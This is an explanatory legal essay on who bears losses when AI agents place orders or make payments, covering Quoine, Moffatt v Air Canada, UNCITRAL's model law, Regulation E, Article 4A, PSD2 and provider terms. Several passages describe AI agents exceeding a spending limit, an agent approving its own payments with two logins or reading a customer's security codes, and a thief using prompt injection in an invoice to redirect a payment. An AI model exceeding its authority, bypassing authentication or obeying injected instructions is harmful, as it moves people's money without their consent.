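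Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and thought it artificial to ask what Boonen had foreseen when he wrote the program. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning about the trades. Boonen had answered that question himself at 6:15 the next morning, when he sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have let Quoine cancel the trades, since nobody had yet relied on them in a way that made reversal unfair.

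Mance's test is easier to apply to AI agents than the majority's reasoning, which depends on the programs being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. A court could trace the price of 10 bitcoin to the man who typed it in. An AI agent built on a language model may respond differently to the same request, and nobody at the provider will have thought about what the agent should offer for Maria's flour. The trial judge had expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that might be said "to have a mind of its own". A court could perhaps look at Maria's knowledge instead, since the majority was also willing to consider what the person running a program had learned. But the majority did not have to decide this, and a Singapore judgment does not bind American courts.

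Although B2C2 won, the trial judge declined to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin, which had risen sharply in price, and left the amount of damages for a later hearing. The Court of Appeal rejected B2C2's separate claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust for it.

### Moffatt v Air Canada: a chatbot's wrong answer

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) came before the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia. In that case, the software belonged to the seller and the sums were much smaller.

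Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought a flight to Toronto for C$794.98 and later a return flight for C$845.38, then applied for the discount within a week of the first purchase. Air Canada refused to pay the refund, although one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and offered to have it updated.

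The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which is a civil wrong rather than a breach of contract. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly gave inaccurate information, and that relying on it was reasonable and caused a loss. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

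The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. It made two addition errors of C$10 each, and the damages should have been C$670.88, the difference between the fares by its own figures.

The tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* held the airline liable for failing to take reasonable care. It did not find that the chatbot had made a contract for a cheaper ticket, although people often cite the case as proof that companies must honour whatever their AI says. A company that had tested its chatbot properly might therefore have a defence against a similar claim. Air Canada also argued its case poorly, giving the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked and relying on contract terms that it never produced. A few days after the decision, Hedley (2024) called it low-level and said that it analysed the problem only superficially, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024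 BCCRT 149*, a message to other legal scholars.

The case is still useful on attribution. The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for the chatbot's answer because the airline had put the chatbot on its website. It didn't ask whether anyone at Air Canada had approved the answer, or whether the chatbot had authority to give it. If a court took the same approach to a user's AI agent, Maria would be responsible for false statements her agent made to the mill about the bakery's finances, at least if she had been careless in letting it make them.

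### The international model law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 to fill some of the gaps in the older statutes, and later published the text with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). A model law has no force until a country enacts it. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly recommended that all states consider this one favourably when they write or revise laws on electronic commerce.

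The model law expressly covers systems that are not deterministic, so it avoids the difficulty that *Quoine* leaves open. Much of the rest resembles UETA, including the rule that a contract does not lose its validity solely because no human reviewed it. Article 7, on attribution, goes further than the American statutes. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing the actions of an automated system, that procedure governs between them. If they haven't, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". This points to Maria rather than the provider, which section 9 of UETA does not do.

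An agreed procedure also has a stronger effect under article 7 than a security procedure does under UETA. In American law, the bakery's login is one piece of evidence about who placed the order, unless the parties have agreed to give it a greater effect. Under the model law, if Maria and the mill have agreed to treat every order from that login as the bakery's, the bakery is bound by each one. That gives the mill certainty but could leave Maria responsible for orders a thief places using the login.

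The words "for that purpose" could lead to disputes. If Maria uses an AI agent only to pay invoices and it orders flour without being told to, she could argue that she never used it for buying. Article 7 would limit this argument, because she can't avoid attribution on the ground of an unexpected outcome alone.

UNCITRAL offers Article 8 to states that want a separate rule on unexpected actions. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the other party is not entitled to rely on an automated system's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it. This is closer to Mance's approach than to the majority's in *Quoine*, since it does not mention programmers or require a mistake about a term. It might not have changed the result, though, because Article 8 does not specify when the other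 party must have this knowledge, and B2C2 had it only the next morning.

Users of AI agents may find the first condition hard to meet because providers commonly warn that their software can make mistakes. A user who has seen such a warning will struggle to argue that she could not reasonably have expected a mistake, although she might say that she expected small errors, not an order for ten years' supply of flour.

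Because the model law leaves so much to agreement, standard contract terms could become as important as legislation. The European Law Institute is preparing such terms for dealings between businesses, in collaboration with UNCITRAL. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft from May 2026 that the Institute's governing bodies have not yet approved. Businesses could adopt such terms without waiting for a legislature, but they would not help a consumer, or a bakery that orders from a mill with no written contract.

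### Maria's flour

Suppose Maria tells her AI agent to buy flour for the bakery and to spend no more than $2,000 on any order. The agent orders 200 bags from a mill's website at the normal price of $20 each, $4,000 in total. The mill's software accepts the order, and no human sees it until the lorry arrives. Maria wants to send the flour back.

Section 14 of UETA prevents her from arguing that two programs cannot make a contract. Section 10(2) does not help her either, because the mistake was her AI agent's and not her own. The outcome depends on how a court treats the limit.

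If the AI agent is only a tool, its order is the bakery's order, and the bakery owes $4,000. The limit was a setting on Maria's own equipment, and a buyer whose equipment fails cannot normally pass the cost to the seller. UETA's drafters supported this result with the general rule that people are responsible for what their tools do, because a tool has no "independent volition". Maria's lawyer would dispute that reason but would still have to explain why the mill should bear the loss from software that Maria chose.

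If agency rules apply by analogy, the AI agent had no actual authority to spend $4,000, because a human assistant who had read the same instruction could not reasonably have believed that Maria allowed it. If actual authority were the only test, the order would not bind the bakery. Two separate orders of $2,000 on the same morning would be a harder case, since Maria's limit applied to each order.

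*Apparent authority.* The mill may be able to hold the bakery to the order anyway, depending on what Maria has led it to believe. If she registered the AI agent on the bakery's account and has paid for its orders for the past year, the mill can reasonably assume that it may buy flour. An order twice the usual size is unlikely to change this, because bakeries have busy seasons. The mill's position is much weaker if it has never dealt with the bakery and the AI agent announced that it was buying on the bakery's behalf, because Maria herself has then told the mill nothing. It is weaker still if the order came with a mandate showing the $2,000 limit. The mill's software then had the information it needed to reject the order, and the mill would find it hard to argue that its belief was reasonable just because no employee had looked at the mandate.

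If the order does bind the bakery, Maria can try to have it set aside for mistake. American law lets a party escape a contract over a one-sided mistake in some cases where the other side had reason to know of the mistake and the mistaken party did not bear the risk. UETA's drafters refer to these rules, which come from the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*. Maria would probably fail because an order for 200 bags at the normal price gives a mill no reason to suspect a mistake. She might also be found to have borne the risk, since she decided to let the AI agent order without checking. Her chances would be better if the agent had ordered 20,000 bags for a shop with two ovens, or had agreed to pay $5,000 a bag.

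In Singapore, she would also face the objection from *Quoine* that her mistake was about her software, not about a term of the sale. Article 8 of the model law would not require a mistake about a term, but she would still have to show that the mill should have known she did not expect the order.

On the most likely facts, the bakery has to pay for all 200 bags. It had dealt with the mill before and had not told it about the limit, and nothing about the order looked wrong. If the mill knew about the limit, the bakery should win even on the tool view, because the mill would have had reason to know that the order was a mistake.

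If the flour arrives and Maria starts baking with it even though she knows the AI agent exceeded its limit, a court could find that she has ratified the order. The bakery would then owe the full $4,000, even if it had not been liable that morning.

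## Who bears the loss when an AI agent makes a wrong payment?

Whether the bakery owes the mill for 200 bags of flour is a matter between buyer and seller. Different law governs getting money back from a bank, and the outcome depends mostly on which kind of account the money left and whether the payment counts as authorised.

Suppose Maria asks her AI agent, which has her online banking login, to pay her roofer $4,000 from her personal account. The agent might pick the wrong name from her list of payees and send the money to a stranger, or a thief might steal the login from the agent and send $4,000 to himself.

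### Regulation E

Regulation E, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, protects American consumers against unauthorised electronic payments. It covers debit card purchases, online bill payments and most transfers through apps if the account is for personal, family or household use. It generally does not cover wire transfers.

Under section 1005.2(m), a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. Apparent authority is not part of this test, so the bank's reasonable belief that the order was genuine makes no difference.

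Banks rely on an exception under which a transfer does not count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the "access device" to the person who initiated it, unless she has already told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. An access device is a card, code or other means of reaching the account. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) uses the same definition and adds that an access device includes a username and password. The CFPB's official commentary applies the exception to a family member or co-worker who does more than the consumer allowed, and makes the consumer fully liable until she notifies the bank. The exception does not cover someone who obtained the device from her by robbery or fraud.

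Section 1005.6 limits what a consumer can lose to unauthorised transfers, depending on how quickly she reports the problem. If she tells the bank within two business days of learning that her card or password was lost or stolen, she bears at most $50. If she takes longer, the maximum is $500, but the bank can charge her more than $50 only for transfers made after the two days that a prompt report would have prevented. She also has 60 days from the date the bank sends a statement to report any unauthorised transfer on it. If she misses that deadline, there is no cap on her liability for transfers made after the 60 days that a timely report would have prevented.

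A customer's carelessness does not raise these limits. Under the commentary, they apply even if she writes her PIN on her debit card. If the dispute reaches court, the bank has to prove that the transfer was authorised.

### Is an AI agent a "person"?

Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation. Maria gave her password to software, which is neither, so she could argue that the exception for furnished access does not apply to her. She could also point out that the commentary's examples are all human beings.

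However, the main definition also uses the word "person", because a transfer is unauthorised only if a person other than the consumer initiated it. If the AI agent is not a person and no thief is involved, the person who initiated the transfer was most likely Maria herself. She would then lose under the main definition, before the exception was considered.

Maria's best reply is that the provider made the transfer. A company is legally a person, its software chose the payee, and she never authorised a payment to a stranger. She would add that the exception covers people whom a consumer has chosen to trust with her account, whereas she was using a product. Courts tend to read consumer protection statutes generously, so this argument might succeed. But she would have to claim both that the provider made the transfer and that it had not received the password.

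On the bank's reading, Maria bears the $4,000 loss wherever the software ran. If she typed her password into a service on the provider's computers, she furnished it to the provider and is liable for the provider's transfers until she tells the bank to stop them. If the software ran on her own laptop, it was her tool and she made the transfer herself. Reporting the payment as a bank error wouldn't help, because the bank sent the money where it was told to.

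Maria has a much stronger case over the theft. The thief is a human being who had no actual authority, and she got nothing from the transfer. She also did not give him the password. The bank could argue that she gave it to a provider that failed to protect it, but the exception covers only transfers initiated by the person who received the access device from her. If Maria lent her debit card to her brother and a pickpocket took it from him, the pickpocket's withdrawals would still be unauthorised.

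It's harder to say who bears the loss when a thief never logs in. He might hide instructions in an invoice that the AI agent reads, a technique called prompt injection, so that the agent sends him $4,000 using Maria's login. If the agent is a tool, the thief initiated the transfer by taking control of it, much as he might with a virus on her computer, and Regulation E protects her. If a court instead compares the agent to a human assistant who fell for a fake invoice, the assistant initiated the transfer, and Maria pays. Treating the agent as a tool therefore helps Maria here, though it hurts her when the agent makes an ordinary mistake.

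### The $4,000 transfer

The table shows Maria's share of the loss under Regulation E. "On time" means within two business days of learning about the problem, and "late" means after that but within 60 days of the statement.

| What happened | Unauthorised, reported on time | Unauthorised, reported late | Authorised | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI agent picked the wrong payee | $50 at most | $50 at most | $4,000 | Authorised |
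| A thief stole the login and paid himself | $50 | $50 or $500 | $4,000 | Unauthorised |

A customer who reports late may owe $50 or $500, depending on when the thief took the money. Suppose Maria learns on Monday that her password has leaked but doesn't report it until the following week. If the thief takes the $4,000 on Tuesday, she owes only $50, because she had until the end of Wednesday to report the leak. If he takes the money on Friday, she owes $500 and the bank absorbs $3,500, provided the bank can show that a report by Wednesday would have stopped him.

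The unauthorised columns are mostly theoretical when the AI agent itself makes the mistake. If a court did treat the transfer as unauthorised, Maria might owe nothing, because the $50 and $500 limits apply to lost or stolen access devices, and none was lost or stolen here.

Theft victims can lose the most by not reading their statements. Suppose the thief tests Maria's account with a $100 payment in March, and she doesn't report it when it appears on her statement. If he takes $4,000 more than 60 days after the bank sent that statement, she can lose the whole $4,000, even if the theft is undisputed.

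If the money went to a stranger by mistake, Maria can also ask him to return it. The law of unjust enrichment generally supports her claim, but she has to find him, and he may already have spent the money.

### What banks changed in November 2026

Several large American banks rewrote their customer terms in November 2026 to deal with outside AI agents. Citi (2026) went furthest, adding a section H to its online user agreement. The section covers software that acts for a customer in an "autonomous, semi-autonomous, or non-autonomous" way, which is broad enough to include a simple script. Citi cautions customers against using such software. If a customer gives it her login or otherwise lets it into her account, Citi will treat whatever it does as authorised by her.

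Section H expressly covers hacked agents. If the login the customer gave the AI agent is "further shared, leaked, or otherwise distributed", Citi will also treat what other people or other AI agents do with it as authorised. Citi accepts no duty to check whether a payment matches the customer's instructions. A separate sentence makes the customer responsible for the agent's misunderstandings and for actions beyond its authority, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law". The sentence on leaked logins does not contain that exception. The section does not apply to AI tools that Citi itself provides.

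Wells Fargo's notice *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) describes terms that took effect on November 24. Under these terms, requests that arrive through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you", and the customer is responsible for managing the tool's access. The notice does not mention hacked tools. The previous agreement, from May, already made customers responsible for transactions by their authorised representatives, including ones they "did not want or intend", unless the law forbids this. But it defined a representative as a person, so a customer could have argued that software didn't count.

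PNC and Citizens both decline responsibility for AI agents that a customer has let into her account. PNC changed its terms on November 18, and Citizens emailed its customers the same week to warn them that they are responsible for everything an AI assistant does. 송 (2026), a Korean journalist drawing on American outlets, describes both changes in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* and attributes an explicit rule on hacked agents only to Citi.

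The warning from Citizens changed little. An earlier copy of Citizens Bank's *Citizens Digital Terms and Conditions* already held a customer who shared her password responsible for the third party's payments, "even if that third-party exceeds your authorization". It also held her responsible for "any other issues" that arose from sharing it, which could include a leak. However, the bank's right to act on instructions from someone using her password was subject to separate provisions on unauthorised use.

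### Can a bank contract out of Regulation E?

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised transfers. Under section 1693l, an agreement with a consumer cannot waive the rights the Act gives her, though a bank can offer her better terms.

When an AI agent makes a mistake, Citi's section H probably removes little protection from Maria, because she would most likely bear that loss under Regulation E anyway. But the sentence on leaked logins defines a thief's transfer as authorised, although it is unauthorised under the regulation. 송 relays the point that such a definition takes the transfer out of the protected category before a dispute begins.

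Regulation E depends on actual authority, and a thief has none because he has no reason to believe that Maria wants him to have her money. Citi could reply that customers can grant authority as widely as they like, and that Maria did so by agreeing to these terms, without waiving any right. This argument is weak because if a bank could create authority for thieves by writing it into the agreement, the $50 limit would protect nobody.

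The CFPB took a similar view in 2021, in published questions and answers on electronic transfers. It concluded that a bank cannot rely on an agreement that removes Regulation E's protection from a customer who has shared account information with a third party. But it accepted that a customer may really have given the third party authority, so the guidance does not change how mistakes by an authorized agent are treated. The CFPB was not writing about AI agents, and staff guidance of this kind does not bind a court.

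No American agency has taken a public position on the November terms, according to 송, and no court appears to have tested how Regulation E applies to an AI agent. Regulators privately welcomed the banks' restrictions in October, but they were reacting to limits on access, not to terms about who pays. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers expect AI agents to test consumer protection law and lead to litigation. A clear precedent may still take years, because few people will fight a bank alone over $4,000 and customer agreements can keep disputes out of court. The May version of the Wells Fargo agreement, for example, sends most disputes to private arbitration and bars class actions.

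A customer who wants to stop using an AI agent should tell her bank as well as the provider. Under Regulation E, her liability for a person she gave access to ends when she notifies the bank. She may also have to change her password. PNC's *Sharing Your Account Information* explains that a customer has to do this to cut off apps that use her own login, and that these apps do not appear in the bank's list of connected apps.

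### The bakery's account

If the $4,000 leaves the bakery's account instead, Regulation E doesn't apply, because the account is not for personal use. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that every state has enacted, governs most transfers that a business orders its bank to make. It has no $50 limit, and either the bakery or the bank bears the whole loss.

The bakery bears the loss if it authorised the payment order or is bound by it under agency law. If its AI agent pays the wrong mill, the same arguments therefore apply as for the flour order, and the bakery will usually lose them. The main difference from Regulation E is that the bakery can also be liable for a payment that nobody authorised, if it agreed on a security procedure with the bank, the procedure was commercially reasonable, and the bank followed it in good faith.

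Who bears the loss can depend heavily on the bank's security procedure, as two lawsuits over hacked company accounts show. In *Patco v. People's United Bank* (2012), thieves used a Maine construction company's login to order about $589,000 in transfers. The bank's system asked for the same security answers on nearly every payment, which made them easier to steal, and the bank did nothing when the system flagged the payments as highly suspicious. The federal appeals court held that the procedure was not commercially reasonable. In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), the bank won after hackers took $440,000 from a property title company. The bank had offered a setting that required a second employee to approve each payment, and the company had turned it down.

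An AI agent could defeat that kind of protection even if no one refuses it. If Maria gives the agent both her login and her bookkeeper's, it can approve its own payments, and a thief who takes over the agent can do the same.

Even if the bank followed a reasonable procedure, the bakery can escape liability by proving that the thief got in neither through someone it had entrusted with payments nor through a source it controlled. It doesn't matter whether the bakery was at fault. If the thief took the login from its AI agent, the bakery seems to remain liable. Maria could argue that the provider, not the bakery, controlled the computers from which the login leaked, but she would have to prove it.

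Under Article 4A, Maria can help protect the bakery in advance by restricting in writing which payments the bank may accept. The bank can't rely on its security procedure if it had time to act on that instruction but ignored it. If Maria has given the bank a written $2,000 limit and it sends $4,000 to a thief, the bakery should get its money back. But a bank need not follow an instruction that conflicts with its written agreement with the customer. Citi provides that its online agreement overrides company documents, such as a banking resolution, that give a person narrower authority. Maria would therefore need to get the bank to accept the limit, not just record it in the bakery's own papers.

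Other parts of the agreement favour the bank. Customers acknowledge that Citi's security procedures are commercially reasonable, although a judge would decide this in a dispute. They accept that the procedures check who authorised a payment and are not designed to detect mistakes in it. Business customers take responsibility for unauthorised access by employees or third parties who use their login.

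Mistakes in account numbers are especially risky. If the AI agent enters the mill's name with a stranger's account number, the receiving bank can generally pay by number alone unless it knows that the name and number don't match. Citi's wire transfer terms make the customer bear losses from an incorrect account number.

When Article 4A requires a bank to refund an unauthorised payment, the bank owes the full $4,000 plus interest. The bakery can lose the interest if it reports the payment more than 90 days after the bank notifies it, and it loses the right to the refund if it doesn't report the payment within a year of that notice.

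### Paying by card

In a card payment, the merchant can also bear the loss. Federal law and the private rules of card networks such as Visa and Mastercard both govern these payments.

Regulation Z, the federal rule for credit cards, limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, however late she reports it. If a thief steals Maria's credit card number from her AI agent and spends $4,000, she owes $50 at most. She will often owe nothing under the card networks' "zero liability" policies, though these have exceptions, including for some commercial cards. The federal limit also covers business credit cards, but a company with ten or more employee cards can agree to different terms. A small bakery that pays the mill by credit card is therefore much better protected against a thief than one that pays by bank transfer.

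Regulation Z gives a customer whose AI agent overspends no more protection than Regulation E does. Its definition of unauthorised use excludes use by anyone with actual, implied or apparent authority. The commentary uses the same example of a family member or co-worker who exceeds the cardholder's permission, and again makes the cardholder liable until she notifies the card company.

The difference between credit and debit cards that PYMNTS reported from the Clearing House conference matters mainly when the purchase itself goes wrong. Federal law lets credit card users dispute a charge for goods that the seller did not deliver as agreed, and withhold the disputed amount while the card company investigates. Regulation E gives debit card users no comparable right because it covers errors in the transfer, not the quality of what they bought, so they have to rely on the card network's rules.

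Those rules let the cardholder's bank reverse a payment through a chargeback. The cardholder complains to her bank, which sends the dispute to the merchant's bank under one of the network's listed reasons. The merchant can accept the loss or respond with evidence, such as proof of delivery. If the banks still disagree, the network decides. Visa sorts dispute reasons into four groups: fraud, authorisation problems, processing errors, and consumer disputes such as missing or defective goods.

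A mistaken order by an AI agent fits none of these groups well. Say Maria asks for a $400 kitchen mixer and her agent buys a $4,000 commercial one. The shop charged the correct price and delivered the mixer the agent ordered, which matched its description. No thief was involved, so it would be false to report the purchase as fraud. Unless the shop accepts returns, Maria probably has to pay. She would have a stronger case if the shop had shown the agent a misleading price or sent a different model.

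When an online purchase is fraudulent, the merchant usually bears the loss. The loss generally moves to the cardholder's bank if the merchant used 3-D Secure, a system in which that bank checks the cardholder's identity during the purchase. This gives merchants a reason to want extra checks on AI agents, even if they lose some sales. Visa and Mastercard both announced programmes in April 2025 to give AI agents their own payment tokens, so that purchases by agents can be recognised. A record of what the shopper asked for would help to settle a dispute over an agent's mistaken purchase, but only if the network's rules also make somebody other than the shopper responsible for the loss.

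### Europe and the United Kingdom

European law puts more weight on how the bank checked the payment. The 2015 Payment Services Directive (PSD2) normally requires banks to use strong customer authentication when a customer accesses her account online or makes an electronic payment. The bank must check at least two of three things: something she knows, such as a password; something she has, such as her phone; and something she is, such as her fingerprint. For an online payment, the approval must also be tied to a specific amount and payee.

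Suppose Maria lives in Dublin and the payment is €4,000. If it was unauthorised, the bank must refund her by the end of the next business day unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect her of fraud and reports them to the authorities. The bank can make her bear up to €50 of a loss from stolen credentials. If the bank did not require strong authentication, she bears nothing unless she acted fraudulently. If she failed, through gross negligence, in her duty to keep her credentials safe, she can bear the full €4,000.

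Users of AI agents in Europe face a real risk of being found grossly negligent, whereas carelessness is irrelevant under Regulation E. A European bank could argue that a customer was grossly negligent if she gave her password to an unlicensed AI agent against the bank's warnings. Using a licensed payment company cannot be negligent in itself, because PSD2 allows these companies to start payments from a customer's account with her consent. A court would probably look at what the customer knew and how the agent stored her details.

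Strong authentication would probably have prevented the wrong payment to the roofer, but it could also leave Maria to bear the loss. Her phone would show the amount and the payee before she approved, so she could refuse if she noticed the wrong name. If she approved without looking, the payment would be authorised, and she could hardly blame the AI agent for a payee she had confirmed. The same applies to the American idea of keeping a human in charge of money leaving an account, which Bank of America favours, according to Albu. It reduces mistakes, but it also gives the bank good evidence that the customer approved any mistaken payments that still go through.

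An AI agent might also pass the check by itself, for example if it has the password and can read the codes the bank sends to Maria's phone. The bank's records would then look the same as if she had made the payment herself. Under PSD2, the bank must prove that a payment was authenticated. A record of authentication is not necessarily enough to prove that Maria authorised the payment, but she would still have to explain why the agent had her codes.

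Since October 2025, eurozone banks have also had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number before a customer approves a transfer, and warn her if it doesn't. A bank that fails to make this check may have to refund a payment that went to the wrong payee as a result. If the bank gives the warning and the AI agent approves the transfer anyway, the customer will normally bear the loss. The check can't help when the agent picks the wrong person from her payee list, because that person's name and account number match.

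These consumer rules do not fully protect a company like the bakery, because banks and business customers can agree to drop several of them, including the liability limits and the rules on proof. However, EU countries may choose to treat very small businesses as consumers.

The EU is replacing much of PSD2 with a Payment Services Regulation, which will apply directly in every member state. The European Commission proposed it in June 2023, and Parliament and Council negotiators reached a provisional agreement in November 2025. The regulation has a long transition period, so PSD2 still governs payments made in December 2026.

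The agreed changes focus on fraud. Banks will have to refund customers who approve a payment because a fraudster pretended to be their bank, provided they report the fraud to the police and the bank. A transaction that a fraudster starts or alters will count as unauthorised. This rule could matter a great deal for AI agents, because it seems to cover cases where a thief uses hidden instructions to change where an agent sends money. It does not help a customer whose agent made a mistake.

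Britain goes further for some payments that customers approve themselves. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse consumers, very small businesses and charities that fraudsters trick into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, and the sending bank may deduct up to £100. A small British bakery could claim under this scheme if Maria paid a fake invoice herself. If her AI agent paid it, the bank could object that the fraudster had deceived a program, not a customer. The scheme excludes payments sent to the wrong person by mistake, so it would not cover the roofer's £4,000 in any case.

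## When is the maker or operator of an AI agent liable?

If Maria cannot get her $4,000 back from the bank or from the stranger who received it, the provider is the obvious party left to sue. She could argue that the provider broke its contract, built the AI agent carelessly, sold a defective product, or is liable for the agent's wrongs as an employer is for an employee's. All four claims are difficult for someone who has lost only money.

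### What providers promise

To claim in contract, Maria has to show that the provider broke a promise and that this caused her loss. Providers promise very little. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, make users responsible for what AI agents do on their behalf, for supervising them, and for any transactions. Users must promptly raise errors with "the relevant financial institution or payment provider". If that institution is Citi, its November terms treat whatever the agent did as authorised by the customer.

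Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the user responsible for all "Actions" and warn that these may not "operate as you intended". Users also agree not to rely on an action without independently confirming its accuracy. This is an odd condition for software meant to act without much review.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supply their services "as is" and cap what they will pay. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) set the cap at $100 or what the user paid for the service over the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Anthropic's cap is the same except that it counts only six months of fees. If Maria pays $20 a month, she could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic.

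These terms apply only as far as the law allows. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* relays a suggestion that courts might refuse to enforce disclaimers that put all responsibility on users. They could do so under the doctrine of unconscionability, which covers grossly unfair terms that a customer had no real chance to negotiate. Courts use it sparingly, and a cap is less extreme than a total disclaimer. Maria can at least get a hearing cheaply in small claims court. OpenAI's terms send most disputes to arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days, but they allow small claims cases, and $4,000 is within the limit in most states.

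### Carelessness and defects

A negligence claim does not depend on a promise, but Maria would have to prove that the provider owed her a duty of care, breached it, and so caused a kind of loss that the law compensates. The last requirement may defeat her claim at the outset, because American courts generally do not allow negligence claims for purely financial loss, especially between parties whose contract could have dealt with the risk. There are exceptions for some professional services and for careless false statements. The second exception resembles the ground on which Moffatt won against Air Canada. Maria would therefore have a better argument if the AI agent had wrongly assured her that the roofer had received the money, and she had lost the chance to recall the payment as a result.

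If she gets past that rule, she still has to show what the provider did wrong, but the provider holds the test results and the logs. She may also be unable to reproduce the error, because the same instruction may produce a correct payment the next time. If several companies contributed to the AI agent, each can blame the others.

The provider may also argue that nobody could have foreseen this error. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on personal injuries caused by AI agents, expects developers to claim that the chain of events was too novel or obscure to predict. The article rejects that reasoning because it puts responsibility in the wrong place. The objection seems right for payments too, since a wrong payee is a foreseeable kind of mistake even if the path to it is strange. The provider's own terms may also help Maria, since the provider can hardly call a wrong action unforeseeable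 after warning customers that actions may go wrong.

Product liability allows some claims without proof of carelessness. American law recognises defects in manufacture, design, and instructions or warnings. To decide whether a design is defective, many courts weigh the product's risks against its usefulness and the cost of a safer version. Maria could argue that a safer AI agent would have asked her to confirm the payee. The provider would reply that constant confirmations defeat the purpose of using an agent, and that one error does not make an agent with a very low error rate defective. American courts disagree about whether software is a product at all. Even if it is, product liability mainly covers injuries and damage to property other than the product itself, not money sent to the wrong person.

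A third party such as the flour mill faces most of the same obstacles, though it never agreed to the provider's terms. If the mill sued the provider and won, the bakery could still have to cover the loss. OpenAI requires business users to cover its costs from third-party claims over their use of the service, and Anthropic requires this of consumers as well.

### Answering for someone else's wrong

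Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. The injured person must prove the employment relationship, the employee's wrong, and a connection between that wrong and the job. The doctrine is hard to apply to software, which owes no legal duties and so cannot commit a wrong.

The law firm Baker McKenzie nevertheless expects courts applying agency principles to look to the people and companies behind an AI agent. They will not necessarily look to the provider. Maria gave the agent its task and could stop it at any time, so she may look more like its employer than the company that built it does. Applying vicarious liability by analogy could then help the mill sue Maria's company without helping Maria.

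Providers face a greater risk of liability when they take over work that their customer's staff used to do. *Agentic AI Is Reshaping Commerce. Is the Law Ready?* (Zerbo, 2026) cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court let discrimination claims go ahead against a company whose AI software screened job applicants for employers. The ruling came early in the case, under employment law, and did not decide whether the company had discriminated.

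### Judging software that has no intentions

Some claims depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended. For example, suppose Maria's AI agent falsely tells the mill that the bakery has no debts. The mill can normally sue for fraud only if someone knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true, and Maria may never have seen the message.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, want to prevent people from escaping liability or getting a lighter duty by replacing a human agent with software. Under their proposal, the law would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Where a human defendant would be liable only for acting knowingly or recklessly, the test would instead be whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the program behaved reasonably. Where the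 law already holds humans to a higher standard, as it does trustees, that standard would still apply.

Ayres and Balkin mainly argue that the reasons for examining a defendant's state of mind do not apply to programs. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that a man accused of making threats understood how his messages would come across, because people might otherwise hold back lawful speech for fear of making a mistake. Ayres and Balkin point out that a program has no liberty to protect and does not hold back out of fear.

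This argument is persuasive about the program itself, but the people who build and use it can become timid. A provider liable for every unreasonable falsehood may withdraw a useful feature. Ayres and Balkin think a negligence standard is flexible enough to avoid this, because it requires only reasonable precautions.

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) dispute the premise that the law must treat AI agents as having no intentions. They draw on experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and developed strategies, and they list factors for deciding when a court should treat AI conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. As the law firm Jones Walker explains, this would not make AI agents legal persons, so a human or company would still pay. Gervais and Nay's proposal differs fairly little in practice from that of Ayres and Balkin, who would also ascribe intentions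 to software where necessary.

A more serious difficulty for Maria is that a reasonableness standard does not settle whom she should sue. Ayres and Balkin would give designers, hosts and users duties that match their roles. If Maria wrote a vague instruction and the provider left out an obvious check, both may have been unreasonable, and a court would have to divide the loss between them. The court would also have to choose a standard for judging the AI agent, which might make fewer mistakes overall than a human bookkeeper but occasionally make one that no bookkeeper would.

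### California's AB 316

California law bars a defendant from arguing "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" when the plaintiff alleges harm from AI that the defendant "developed, modified, or used". This rule, section 1714.46 in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), comes from the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom approved on October 13, 2025.

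*AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, found no case in which a defendant had succeeded with the excuse, and its only example of an attempt was Air Canada's. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that courts might read the bill as barring any evidence about how an AI system behaved. Senators amended the bill on September 2 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available, according to a later analysis, the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025).

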